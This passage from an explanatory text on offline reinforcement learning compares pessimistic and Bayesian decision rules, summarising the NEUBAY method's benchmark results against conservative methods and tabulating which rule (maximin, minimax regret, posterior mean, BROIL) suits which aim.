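Averaging is more useful when the policy can learn while in use. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two slot-machine arms. In the data, arm 0 pays out half the time and arm 1 is never pulled. A policy with a large enough uncertainty penalty always pulls arm 0. A Bayesian policy tries arm 1 a few times and then keeps whichever arm seems better. It loses a little if arm 1 is worse but gains a lot if arm 1 is much better.

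Suppose arm 1's payout rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its average is 0.5, the same as arm 2's, so the Bayesian rule rates the arms equally for a single pull. But the better of the two arms pays 0.625 on average, and a policy can come close to that over many pulls. A language model that answers a prompt once and receives no feedback effectively has a single pull, so averaging gives it only the posterior mean.

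The full method, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of how the environment responds to actions, then trains a policy with memory to maximise its average return across them. It subtracts no penalty for uncertainty, but it still guards against unreliable simulations by stopping a simulated run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data.

Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY set the highest average score on seven, and three of these improvements were statistically significant. Its averages were below those of the best conservative methods:

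| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best conservative method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot-hand tasks | 21.1 | 28.1 (model-based methods only) |
| Maze navigation | 28.8 | 64.9 (model-based methods only) |

NEUBAY's relative performance depended on the data. Ni and colleagues rank it among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, and 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. Adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY tests the effect of caution more cleanly. On the D4RL walking and running tasks, small penalties left the average score at about 80, while the largest reduced it to 57. But on one narrow dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. The researchers chose the settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, as is common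 for these benchmarks, so the scores are better than a developer without such access should expect.

These results weaken the case that all offline learning needs pessimism. They apply less to preference data, because NEUBAY observes numerical rewards and its policy can respond to what happens during a task. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring penalties where safety is critical.

### Matching the rule to the aim

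| Aim | Suitable rule | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid doing worse than an acceptable existing policy | Maximin, with that policy as the reference | The plausible set contains the true reward |
| Stay close to the best policy, whichever reward is correct | Minimax regret | The plausible set contains the true reward, and the data cover the competing policies |
| Earn the most on average | Posterior mean | The prior is realistic, including for responses with little data |
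| Earn a high average while limiting severe losses | BROIL | The posterior is realistic in its tails, and the developer can choose λ |

Maximin and minimax regret need no probabilities, but the developer still has to choose which reward functions to include. For a response with no data, that choice can matter as much as a prior would. When D replaced C, the assumed limit of 5 points almost entirely determined the regret policy.

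The average rule is still risky when a system answers many prompts, because reward errors that all the prompts share don't cancel. A developer who could not tolerate the resulting loss has a reason to use BROIL or the maximin rule instead.

For offline preference data, the maximin rule is easiest to justify when the reference policy is already good enough to keep. If it is poor and the developer has reasonable grounds for a prior, the posterior mean is a better starting point because it can recommend a change without proof that the change is safe under every plausible reward. Minimax regret is harder to recommend when the data include almost no comparisons of strong competitors. More data can make the choice of rule unimportant. After the 12 direct comparisons of A and C described earlier, with 10 wins for C, all of these rules would choose a policy that always produces C.
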